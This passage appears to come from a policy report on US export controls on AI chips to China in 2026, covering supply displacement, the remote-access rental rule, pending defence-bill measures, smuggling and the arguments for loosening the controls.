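Making chips for China displaces supply for US buyers only if the two kinds of chip share an input, such as factory capacity, that input is scarce, and US customers would otherwise have used it. IFP concluded in March 2026 that new H200s almost certainly met all three conditions.

The most direct competition is for memory. The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same HBM3E stacks, each eight dies high, so a stack that goes into one can't go into the other. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight:

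B200s delayed per H200 = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion:

compute lost ÷ compute exported = 0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 1.7

The competition for wafers is less direct. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on different versions of its 4-nanometre process. It says its 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses, shares 85% to 90% of its tools with the 4-nanometre process, so it can convert older production lines to newer chips. Continuing to make H200s could delay those conversions.

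The H200 also overlaps with other leading US AI chips in packaging, since nearly all of them use TSMC's CoWoS technology. The H200 uses the same version of CoWoS as Google's TPU v7, and Blackwell uses another version that shares some of the equipment. Amkor, an American packaging company, reportedly packages most H200s for China, which reduces some of the demand on TSMC.

All three inputs were short when IFP wrote its report:

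- TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity. Some customers were reportedly offering double the usual price.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2026. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory.
- Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS output for 2026, and TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google all the packaging it wanted.

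Nvidia's decisions also showed that the H200 and Rubin compete for manufacturing capacity. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s between January and early March, then stopped while it waited for China to approve imports. It reportedly moved the capacity to Rubin. Later in March, Huang said H200 production would restart.

The figure of 1.7 is an upper limit. IFP assumed that the memory makers couldn't produce any more HBM3E, however much Nvidia offered to pay. Also, not all the missing B200s would have gone to the United States. If a quarter would have gone elsewhere, US customers would lose about 1.3 times what China gained.

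The number of B200s delayed depends on how many new H200s Nvidia makes. The first 250,000 new H200s may have delayed about 190,000 B200s, which is less than 2% of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Selling 3 million H200s would have required making about 2 million new ones, even if Nvidia had sold all its existing stock. That could have delayed 1.5 million B200s, or 15% of Nvidia's output for the year.

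Who would lose out depends on where Nvidia got the capacity. If it used its existing allocation, buyers of Blackwells and Rubins would wait longer. IFP thinks this would hurt xAI more than companies like Google that also have other chips. If Nvidia bought extra capacity from TSMC, other chip designers might get less, including those working for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Even Apple might get less.

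### Chips that Nvidia has already made

Selling H200s from stock takes no wafers or memory from other chips, because Nvidia has already made the H200s. These sales reduce US supply only if a US customer would otherwise have bought those H200s.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in late 2025. With the 250,000 it made in early 2026, it would have had about 950,000 if it sold none in the meantime, more than the 880,000 approved. Nvidia could therefore have filled nearly all the licences from stock, and most of the loss to US customers would have come from making the 250,000 new chips. Nvidia has sold China fewer than 100,000 H200s, so it seems to have made the new chips too early, and US customers may have lost capacity without China gaining the same number of chips.

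IFP found only weak evidence that US customers wanted the older stock. Sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to almost zero. But cloud companies had rented out all of these chips that they owned, and the typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Some US companies might therefore have bought H200s if the price had been lower.

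Chinese buyers offered $27,000, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers charged in the United States, although some large customers could reportedly pay as little as $17,000. IFP suggested that BIS ask Nvidia for its private order and price data, because public information can't settle the question.

Sales from stock could free some compute for US customers. Chinese companies rent perhaps a million H100e abroad, much of it from American cloud companies. If they moved some of their work from rented chips to their own H200s, the cloud companies could rent that capacity to someone else. China's total usable compute would then rise by less than the compute it bought.

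### A limit that rises with each generation

When Trump allowed H200 sales, Nvidia's best chip was a Blackwell, so China was getting chips from one generation earlier. Rubin has since put the H200 two generations behind. To keep China exactly one generation behind, the US government would now have to allow Blackwell sales, and then Rubin sales once Feynman arrives in 2028.

The table shows what this would mean if China bought 880,000 chips in each period.

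| Nvidia's newest generation | Best chip China could buy | Compute in 880,000 chips | Speed compared with Huawei's best chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | H200 | 0.88 million H100e | 2 times the Ascend 950 |
| Rubin | B300 | 3.0 million H100e | 3.4 times the 960DT |
| Feynman | Rubin | 7.8 million H100e | 4.4 times the 970 |

The same number of chips would bring nearly nine times as much compute in 2028 as in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's total output to grow only about fourfold over that period, so these sales would rise from about 4% of its output to about 8%. The 2028 sales would provide nearly eight times the compute that Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM.

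If the US kept the limit at the H200, relief would matter less each year. Huawei has moved its 960DT up from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The chip should match the H200's speed and have twice its memory bandwidth. Chinese companies would still want H200s while Huawei couldn't make enough chips, but the H200 would no longer give them anything that Huawei's best chip couldn't.

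A rising limit would also increase the number of chips China could buy, if the 50% cap stayed in place. IFP estimated that customers had installed 3.1 million Blackwells by the end of 2025. If three-quarters of those were in the United States, the cap would let China buy about 1.2 million. At 2.5 H100e each, they would provide 2.9 million H100e, almost as much as McGuire's 3 million H200s. Nvidia's 2026 Blackwell shipments would probably more than double that allowance.

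The cap would still preserve a substantial US lead. Suppose each generation adds *r* times as much compute in the United States as the one before, and China buys the maximum of every generation except the newest. Adding up all the generations gives:

US compute ÷ compute China has imported = 2 × *r*

If each generation added four times as much compute as the last, the United States would have eight times as much as China had imported. If each added only 2.5 times as much, it would have five times as much. China's own chips and smuggled ones would reduce the lead further. Keeping China one generation behind therefore protects the US lead only while each generation adds much more compute than the last. If shortages of electricity or memory slowed US growth, China would catch up faster under the same rule.

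Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the US should instead set limits that keep its total compute ahead of China's. The type of chip would then matter much less. For example, a limit of 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 would leave room for about 820,000 H200s, 240,000 B300s or 93,000 Rubins. This would be difficult because the government would need to know how much compute China already has. The range of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone is about 1.3 million H100e wide, more than the whole allowance.

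## What would the restrictions of late 2026 change?

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts renting advanced chips abroad, which could cut the compute Chinese companies use by between a quarter and a little over a third. Congress is also close to passing three bills that would keep Blackwell chips out of China until at least mid-2028, make smuggled chips easier to trace and block China from buying more types of chipmaking machines. The limits on machines would mostly affect how many chips China can make towards 2030.

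| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 | Supply it affects | When it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access licences | In force | Rented chips | From February 2027 for existing contracts |
| Licences for five more countries | In force | Smuggled chips | At once, for new shipments |
| Tighter foundry checks | In force | Dies made abroad for Chinese companies | At once, for new orders |
| AI Overwatch Act | Proposed | Chips sold legally to China | On becoming law |
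| Chip Security Act | Proposed | Smuggled chips | Once companies start tracking chips |
| MATCH Act | Proposed | Chips made in China | From about 2028 |

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their foreign data centres since November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). They could still rent the same chips from somebody else, but the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts that too. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and companies from other countries under a US arms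 embargo.

"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s, 222 B300s or 86 Rubins (slightly more than one rack) would reach that threshold. A project like Kimi K3 would take 22 years on 760 H100s.

Splitting the work between sites wouldn't do much to avoid the limit, because it applies to the combined compute of linked data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system. A Chinese company could rent a little compute from each of many unconnected sites, which might be enough for inference but not for a large training run. Replacing a million H100e this way would take about 1,300 separate data centres.

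The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule still covers chips built into foreign-made servers, although US controls often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

The rule requires a licence for China to rent large quantities of restricted chips, though McGuire describes it as a prohibition. BIS will consider each application on its merits. It uses the same standard for the H200, and it approved about 880,000 advanced chips in six months. The rule could therefore stop nearly all large rentals or only a few, depending on how BIS applies it.

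The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will apply a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (A presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.) Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

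### Existing contracts and the chips they would free

Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so slow processing at BIS could interrupt contracts that it would eventually approve.

Operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company like Oracle, which runs a large cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia and needs new Nvidia chips every year. A small operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose. Morrison Foerster also thinks that some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable, so some operators may challenge them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

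ByteDance may be able to keep part of its rented compute, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show a user. The same chips can often run other AI models, so to enforce the exemption, BIS would have to know what the chips are running, which is much harder than knowing who rents them.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese companies got up to a quarter of their compute from rented chips. That is lower than the 36% implied by Zakaria's estimate but close to the 27% implied by King's total of reported deals. If Chinese companies lost access to all their rented chips, they would have only the compute inside China left, which is 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2026 in the earlier illustration. Other customers could then rent the chips that Chinese companies had lost.

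| Compute rented by Chinese companies | Rest of the world's advantage now | Advantage if the rentals end |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 H100e | 12 times | 15 times |
| 1 million H100e | 11 times | 15 times |

The rental figures are from around the end of 2025, and rentals have probably grown since. By the rough formula used earlier, the change would put Chinese AI models another five to seven weeks behind. That estimate may be too low, because the rented chips include Blackwells and some are rented to China's best developers, including Moonshot.

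American cloud companies would probably find new customers easily, since demand already exceeds supply. Data centres in Malaysia that depend on Chinese customers could find it harder. Some might be tempted to sell their servers to smugglers, though moving the chips to a new owner within Malaysia now also requires a licence.

Chinese companies would need more than Huawei's entire 2026 output to replace a million H100e. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be a quicker substitute. If the rule works, the Chinese government will have a stronger reason to let them in.

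### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian cloud company would need one.

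This licence would have been an obstacle for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips. McGuire says its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity in November 2023, four days before it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Suppliers could then ship to it without a licence because, on paper, it wasn't Chinese. The new rule would have required them to apply for one, and BIS could have asked why a company with hardly any cash or customers needed billions of dollars' worth of chips. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped move AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

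Smugglers could switch to other countries. C4ADS found suspicious shipments through India, which isn't one of the five. BIS has warned that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries or requiring licences for more chips.

### Tighter checks at foundries

The November rule also tightens the foundry checks of January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a die isn't for a restricted AI chip when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which such chips can't be exported without a licence. McGuire says the government had not been fully enforcing the earlier restrictions, which were meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

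One failure of export controls can matter a lot. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei, about as many as Huawei needs for all the Ascends it is making in 2026.

While Huawei is short of HBM, more dies alone wouldn't help it much. Secret access to TSMC would be one of the few quick ways for it to get more compute from each gigabyte of HBM, because chips made on TSMC's denser processes could do more arithmetic.

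### How far the three bills have got

The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. House leaders released its text on 8 December. The House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate would then have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it, so none of the three acts is law yet.

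The bills will probably pass. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

The GAIN AI Act, a similar measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025. Nvidia, with support from the White House, then successfully lobbied to have it removed from the defence bill. This time the measures are in the House's final version, and The Business Times reports that support for tighter controls grew in both parties after the hearing with Nvidia's chief executive.

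### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, starting as soon as the bill became law. This would stop the president from offering Blackwells in trade talks, which many people feared he would do in 2025. The ban wouldn't immediately reduce China's supply, because the Trump administration doesn't currently allow those sales.

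If the bill becomes law in late December, the ban will last until at least late June 2028. By then Nvidia may be about to launch Feynman, which would put Blackwell two generations behind its newest chips, as the H200 is today. The ban would therefore block the early part of the rising limit described earlier, under which China could always buy the previous generation. The decision would reopen at about the time Blackwell stopped looking advanced.

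H200 sales could continue, with more conditions. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) reports how the office of Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the Act, describes its provisions. Before approving licences for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports wouldn't reduce US supply, use foundry capacity needed elsewhere or give unauthorised users remote access. It also couldn't give blanket approval for exports.

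The January rule already requires similar promises from the company selling the chips. Under the Act, officials would have to make them to Congress, and could face questions. The promises would be hard to make for newly made H200s, since IFP found that these almost certainly compete with Blackwells for memory. They would be much easier to make for the H200s that Nvidia already has in stock.

McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The November rule already requires them, but if the bill became law, neither this administration nor a later one could withdraw the rule without replacing it.

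### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, so that a buyer couldn't move them to China undetected. Officials now usually learn about smuggling from a tip-off, a customs search or an inventory taken long after the chips have gone.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets an upper limit on the distance:

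maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because network congestion can delay one from a nearby chip. The method is therefore better for clearing honest customers than for catching smugglers, but it would show investigators which data centres to visit.

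Tracking would reduce smuggling gradually as new chips replaced older ones. It probably wouldn't recover the chips already smuggled into China, since their owners have no reason to let the chips respond to location checks.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that Chinese companies need to make their own chips. On 5 December McGuire wrote that it would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which SMIC relies on. After the final text came out on 8 December, he told Shepardson and Freifeld that lawmakers had softened the Act. He said it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy now, which is narrower than the ban he first described.

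The Act could affect foreign companies because their machines often depend on American technology. ASML, for example, makes light sources in San Diego for its deep ultraviolet machines. BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese suppliers from its 2024 equipment controls, but the Act would put pressure on their governments to restrict more sales themselves.

A ban on equipment takes much longer to affect compute than a ban on chips. Making and installing an Ascend chip takes about a year, so even a machine that SMIC could use the day it arrived would add no running chips until a year later. A ban that began in early 2027 would therefore have almost no effect on China's compute before 2028. Chinese companies could delay the effect further by rushing to order machines before it starts, as they did ahead of earlier controls.

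The restrictions might hurt the memory maker CXMT more than SMIC, because memory is the bigger shortage. Like SMIC, CXMT uses immersion machines, and losing access to new ones would make its expansion harder.

The effect would be larger by 2030. If a shortage of machines halved the number of memory wafers that Epoch AI assumes China will process that year, and nothing else changed, Huawei could make 6 to 9 million H100e instead of 12 to 18 million. Chinese-made machines are unlikely to make up the difference by then.

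Restrictions on spare parts and maintenance would work faster than restrictions on new machines, because China's existing machines need both. They would also be riskier for ASML and the Dutch government, since they would affect customers who had bought their machines legally.

### Supply that would remain

Chinese-owned companies inside the United States can still buy advanced chips without a licence, because a sale within the country isn't an export. McGuire cites Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Aivres was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

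The November rule makes that route harder, because Aivres would now need a licence to send chips to a company like Megaspeed in Singapore. Aivres could still buy the chips, and might export them through a country that isn't on the list. It is also doubtful whether the rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, since it requires licences for exports and for transfers abroad.

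Smuggled HBM may be a more important gap. Checks on the location of advanced chips would probably miss it, because it arrives attached to processors too weak to need a licence, and the remote access controls don't cover it. In Epoch AI's scenario of large-scale smuggling, the extra memory would add about 10 million H100e to Huawei's output in 2028, more than China could lose from the rental rule.

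Chinese companies can also still buy weaker processors legally, including the 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that they reportedly ordered in October.

Enforcement depends heavily on private companies, which have to find out who really owns their customers. Most of the rules apply only to what the companies know or should know. At the Senate hearing, Nvidia's chief executive said he couldn't be held responsible for the companies his customers sold chips to. McGuire argues that investigators need to trace how many chips went to each data centre in South-East Asia before the government decides what to do next.

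### Reactions in China and allied countries

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rental rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The Chinese government had earlier called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

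China could carry out the threat. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic products and industrial machines need, and it restricted their export during the 2025 trade dispute. Such a response could hurt the Netherlands and Japan as much as the United States, so both governments have a reason to be cautious about the MATCH Act.

The Dutch government has required licences for all of ASML's immersion machines since 2024, so it could tighten controls without a new American law. The Japanese government would matter too, because Nikon also makes immersion machines and could take some Chinese orders if only ASML stopped selling. If both governments refused to cooperate, the United States could still try to block the machines through their American parts, but that would give ASML and Nikon a reason to replace those parts with non-American ones.

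Resistance from allies helped to end a broader American plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025 amid protests from industry and partner countries, according to Morrison Foerster, and the November rule formally repeals it. The new rule names only five countries, so it should meet less opposition. But those five have a particular grievance, because American cloud companies can bring in chips without the licence that local competitors need.

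## What is the case for loosening the controls?

Selling chips to China gives it more compute, so the case for looser controls depends on what the United States would gain in return. Supporters hope sales would hold back Huawei, pay for American research, slow China's drive for self-sufficiency or improve relations. Their arguments are most convincing for older chips that Nvidia has already made, and much less so for newer chips, memory or chipmaking machines. China's own limits on imports have weakened nearly all of these arguments.

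The Commerce Department has said little about why it loosened the controls. In the January 2026 rule on the H200, its Bureau of Industry and Security cites the need to maintain American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI, but doesn't explain how selling chips to China would help with either. The bureau says more about the rule's conditions, which it designed partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. White House AI adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have made the case for loosening the controls in more detail.

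### Taking customers from Huawei

Sacks mainly argued that American chips would compete with Huawei's in China. Companies that use Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, train their engineers on it and rely on its large libraries of ready-made code. Moving to another company's chips means redoing much of this work. CNAS (2025) argues against selling chips to China, but accepts that this lock-in makes each extra dollar of AI spending more likely to go to American suppliers.

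Huang's written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), argues that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. It also says that America should get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country. The statement doesn't directly ask for sales to China, but Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told senators older American chips should be able to compete abroad if the government permits it. The Next Web reports that he called the collapse of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market a "horrible outcome" for the United States.

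This works only if Chinese companies are free to choose Nvidia and Huawei loses business when they do. The first condition failed almost at once. In July 2025, Sacks said that selling the H20 would limit Huawei's share of the global market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). That December, four days after President Trump allowed H200 sales, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). In the fuller text of the interview in Advisor Perspectives (2025), he explained that the plan was to take market share from Huawei with "lagging" chips, and that the Chinese government had worked this out. Nearly a year later, most of the approved H200s still haven't reached the mainland.

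The second condition isn't met yet either. The Next Web reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. The 880,000 chips that US officials approved would be worth about $24 billion, so delivering them all would have given American companies two-thirds of their combined sales with Huawei. But Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would probably have sold just as many even with that competition. It might have earned less from each chip, since it has raised its prices sharply during the shortage. Those lower earnings would benefit the United States, but by less than the change in market share suggests.

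Chinese developers have also stayed on CUDA despite the controls. By Zakaria's count, about two-thirds of Chinese companies' compute at the end of 2025 came from chips imported, smuggled in or rented abroad, most of them Nvidia's. The November rule on rentals could change this more than the lack of H200s has. Without rented chips, and with Huawei's 2026 output added, foreign chips would provide only about a third of China's compute. If keeping Chinese developers on CUDA is valuable, the rental rule is therefore at least as much of a concern as the limits on sales.

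It is also unclear how long Chinese developers would keep relying on CUDA. DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's software, so switching is expensive but possible for a company with good engineers. No Chinese platform has as strong a hold on developers yet, because Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba each have their own software, and a developer may have to support several. If most Chinese developers settled on Huawei's, it would become a much more serious rival to CUDA.

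The argument should get stronger later in the decade if Chinese memory makers expand and Huawei has chips to spare. But by then, Chinese customers may no longer want old Nvidia chips. The Next Web cites Morgan Stanley figures that Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 generate 50% to 150% more tokens per second than the H20. The H200 will also lose its advantage when Huawei releases the 960DT, now planned for early 2027. To keep winning customers from Huawei, Nvidia would have to sell newer chips, which would also give China far more compute.

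Opponents of sales think market share is the wrong thing to protect. Senator Tim Scott said the AI race was "not simply about market share", according to Hendrix. Republican senator Katie Britt called Huang's position "totally unacceptable". Neither senator addressed supporters' worry that losing customers now could weaken the American lead later.

### Paying for American research

Nvidia says the controls have "fueled America's foreign competitors and cost US taxpayers billions of dollars", according to Advisor Perspectives. Huang estimated the Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg's analysts thought H200 sales alone could bring in $10 billion a year. Nvidia could spend some of that revenue on designing better chips, which would help the United States stay ahead.

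For the controls to hold back research, Nvidia would have to be short of money. These are Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October 2026, with the Chinese sales described earlier:

| | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 |
| Licensed Hopper sales to China | 2.4 |
| Operating expenses, including research | 9.2 |
| Operating income | 77.5 |
| Share buybacks and dividends | 28.1 |

Nvidia could have doubled its research budget in the quarter to April without selling any chips to China. It spent $6.3 billion on research that quarter, 58% more than a year before, and $20.2 billion on buying back its own shares. Its payments to shareholders were three times its total operating expenses. Revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, and almost none of the growth came from licensed sales to China.

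If H200 sales brought in $10 billion a year, Nvidia's gross profit on them would be about $7.5 billion at its average gross margin of about 75%. If Nvidia also absorbed the US government's 25% charge, it would keep $5 billion before tax, about as much as it returns to shareholders every two weeks. Even on Huang's figure of $50 billion, it would keep $25 billion a year, less than it returned to shareholders in that one quarter.

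Revenue from selling newly made chips to China might not be additional, because those chips would displace sales elsewhere. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter without any data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the last quarter, which suggests it expects plenty of demand from other countries. Selling old stock to China is more likely to bring in extra revenue.

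The claim about taxpayers is more reasonable. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 chips, the 25% tariff would have raised about $6 billion. Sudden rule changes have also cost Nvidia money. The halt to H20 sales in 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer needed. That is a good reason to make the rules predictable, but strict rules can be predictable too.

Revenue from China would matter more if spending on AI fell sharply elsewhere. It already matters more to some equipment makers, such as Besi, which would struggle to replace its Chinese customers. But selling China equipment helps it build its own chip industry more than selling it finished chips does, so these sales are also among the riskiest.

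### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that the controls help Huawei improve its chips. If Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip, many would ignore Huawei, whose systems are less efficient and harder to use. The controls force them to try Huawei's chips. Their engineers then find the problems and improve the software, and Huawei learns what its next chip needs. Having these customers lets Huawei improve a chip that would fail in an open market. Liao accepts that the controls also raise China's costs and make it harder to train leading models.

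The 2022 controls can't be the original cause of Chinese investment in chips, because China was trying to build its own chip industry long before then. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. Jin and colleagues point out that technological self-reliance was a national priority in the five-year plans that began in 2016 and 2021. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

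The controls may have increased China's spending on its chip industry. China set up a second national chip fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019, months after the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, and a third fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The third fund was slightly larger than the first two combined. It could be a response to the controls or the continuation of a programme that was already growing. The funds are also only part of China's spending, which includes money from local governments, banks and the companies themselves.

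Loosening the controls doesn't seem to have reduced this support. The week Trump allowed H200 sales, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chipmakers, according to Advisor Perspectives. Chinese officials had presumably started planning the incentives before the announcement, but they have kept most H200s out since then. Sacks himself concluded that they wanted "semiconductor independence".

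The controls probably made more difference to private customers than to the government. Until recently, Chinese AI companies trained nearly all their models on Western hardware, so they were evidently not eager to switch to Chinese chips. Investors seem to think that Chinese chipmakers gain when Nvidia is absent. On 28 August 2025, the day after Nvidia reported almost no progress in selling the H20 to China, Cambricon's shares rose by 15.7% and SMIC's by 10.4%, according to Fortune (2025). However, Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) shows that some of its customers already had US licences to buy the H20 by then. Chinese officials were discouraging the purchases, so at least some of the chipmakers' protection from Nvidia came from China.

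The controls would backfire overall only if the extra demand they create for Huawei's chips helped the company more than the limits on its supplies hurt it. That is hard to believe at present, since a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason Huawei can't serve all the customers it already has.

The argument makes more sense for controls on chips than for controls on HBM and chipmaking machines. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on HBM and machines limits what the company can make for them. Someone who mainly wants to slow Chinese self-sufficiency could therefore support selling chips while restricting HBM and machines more tightly. In the 2025 trade talks, the Chinese government asked for relief on HBM, which suggests that it also thinks these controls hurt its industry most.

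### Efficient and open models

Controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to make their models cheaper to run and free to download. Open-weight models are useful to a country that can't count on foreign technology, because anyone can run and adapt them on whatever chips they have. If these models become popular abroad, they can give Chinese companies influence over the tools that other developers use.

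Jin and colleagues looked for this effect on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted forks, the copies developers make to use or change a project. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese language-model projects gained an extra 0.143 forks per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was clearest around restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese gain is still small, at about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and other events at the time could explain some of it.

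China's open approach to AI predates the chip controls. Chinese policy was encouraging open and collaborative innovation by 2015, and both China and the United States promoted open-source AI before the restrictions escalated. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models, such as attracting users who wouldn't pay an unfamiliar company. They might well have kept publishing them even if they had had more chips.

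Even if scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, that would be a reason to loosen the controls only if they gained more from the efficiency than they lost from having fewer chips. DeepSeek's founder says a lack of compute holds his company back. When Chinese companies publish better methods, US developers can use them too, with far more compute. Jin and colleagues found that company researchers in both countries already work with each other's models. The greater harm to the United States may be that developers in other countries get used to building on Chinese models, but publishing better American models would address that more directly than selling H200s.

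### If chips reach China anyway

Another argument is that the controls cost American companies sales without keeping compute from China. Huang supported this argument on 3 December when he admitted that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also wrote in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling", but he used this to call for more cooperation with the government and didn't suggest dropping the controls.

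The claims that smuggling defeats the controls and that the controls cost Nvidia sales don't fit together well. Nvidia has already sold any smuggled chip once, to an earlier buyer. If Chinese companies could smuggle in every chip they wanted, the controls would cost Nvidia hardly any sales. The sales it does lose are mostly for chips that never reach Chinese companies, and in those cases the controls are working.

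A rough calculation suggests that the controls have kept many AI chips out of China. If Chinese companies had obtained 26% of the foreign AI chips in use at the end of 2025, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, they would have had about 5 million H100e. Zakaria counts about 1.9 million, including smuggled and rented chips. US spending on AI has grown so fast that China's share might have fallen without any controls, and part of the shortfall exists because China discouraged H20 purchases. Even so, only a very large error would eliminate the difference.

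Prices also show that the chips are scarce. The eight-H200 servers on sale in mainland China in October cost about $890,000 each. Early in the year, eight H200s alone would have cost about $240,000 to $270,000 from online sellers in the United States. The rest of the server accounts for some of the gap, and Chinese import limits account for more of it, but such high prices would be hard to explain if smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted.

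When chips are smuggled, nobody in the US government knows who has them, whereas a licensed buyer has to describe its security and its customers. Nvidia can't easily find out who uses chips that pass through several companies. Huang told senators that the final users were "not my customers", according to Mollman and Feldman, and NPR reports that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centres. Legal sales would give officials better information only if they replaced smuggling, and the H200 is a poor substitute for the Blackwells that smugglers offer.

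The case for giving up on the controls would be much stronger if enforcement couldn't improve. Nvidia says it has developed and deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, although Huang warned that some customers and countries might refuse it. It is too early to say that smuggling can't be stopped, because officials haven't yet tried this kind of tracking on a large scale.

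### Older chips as a bargaining tool

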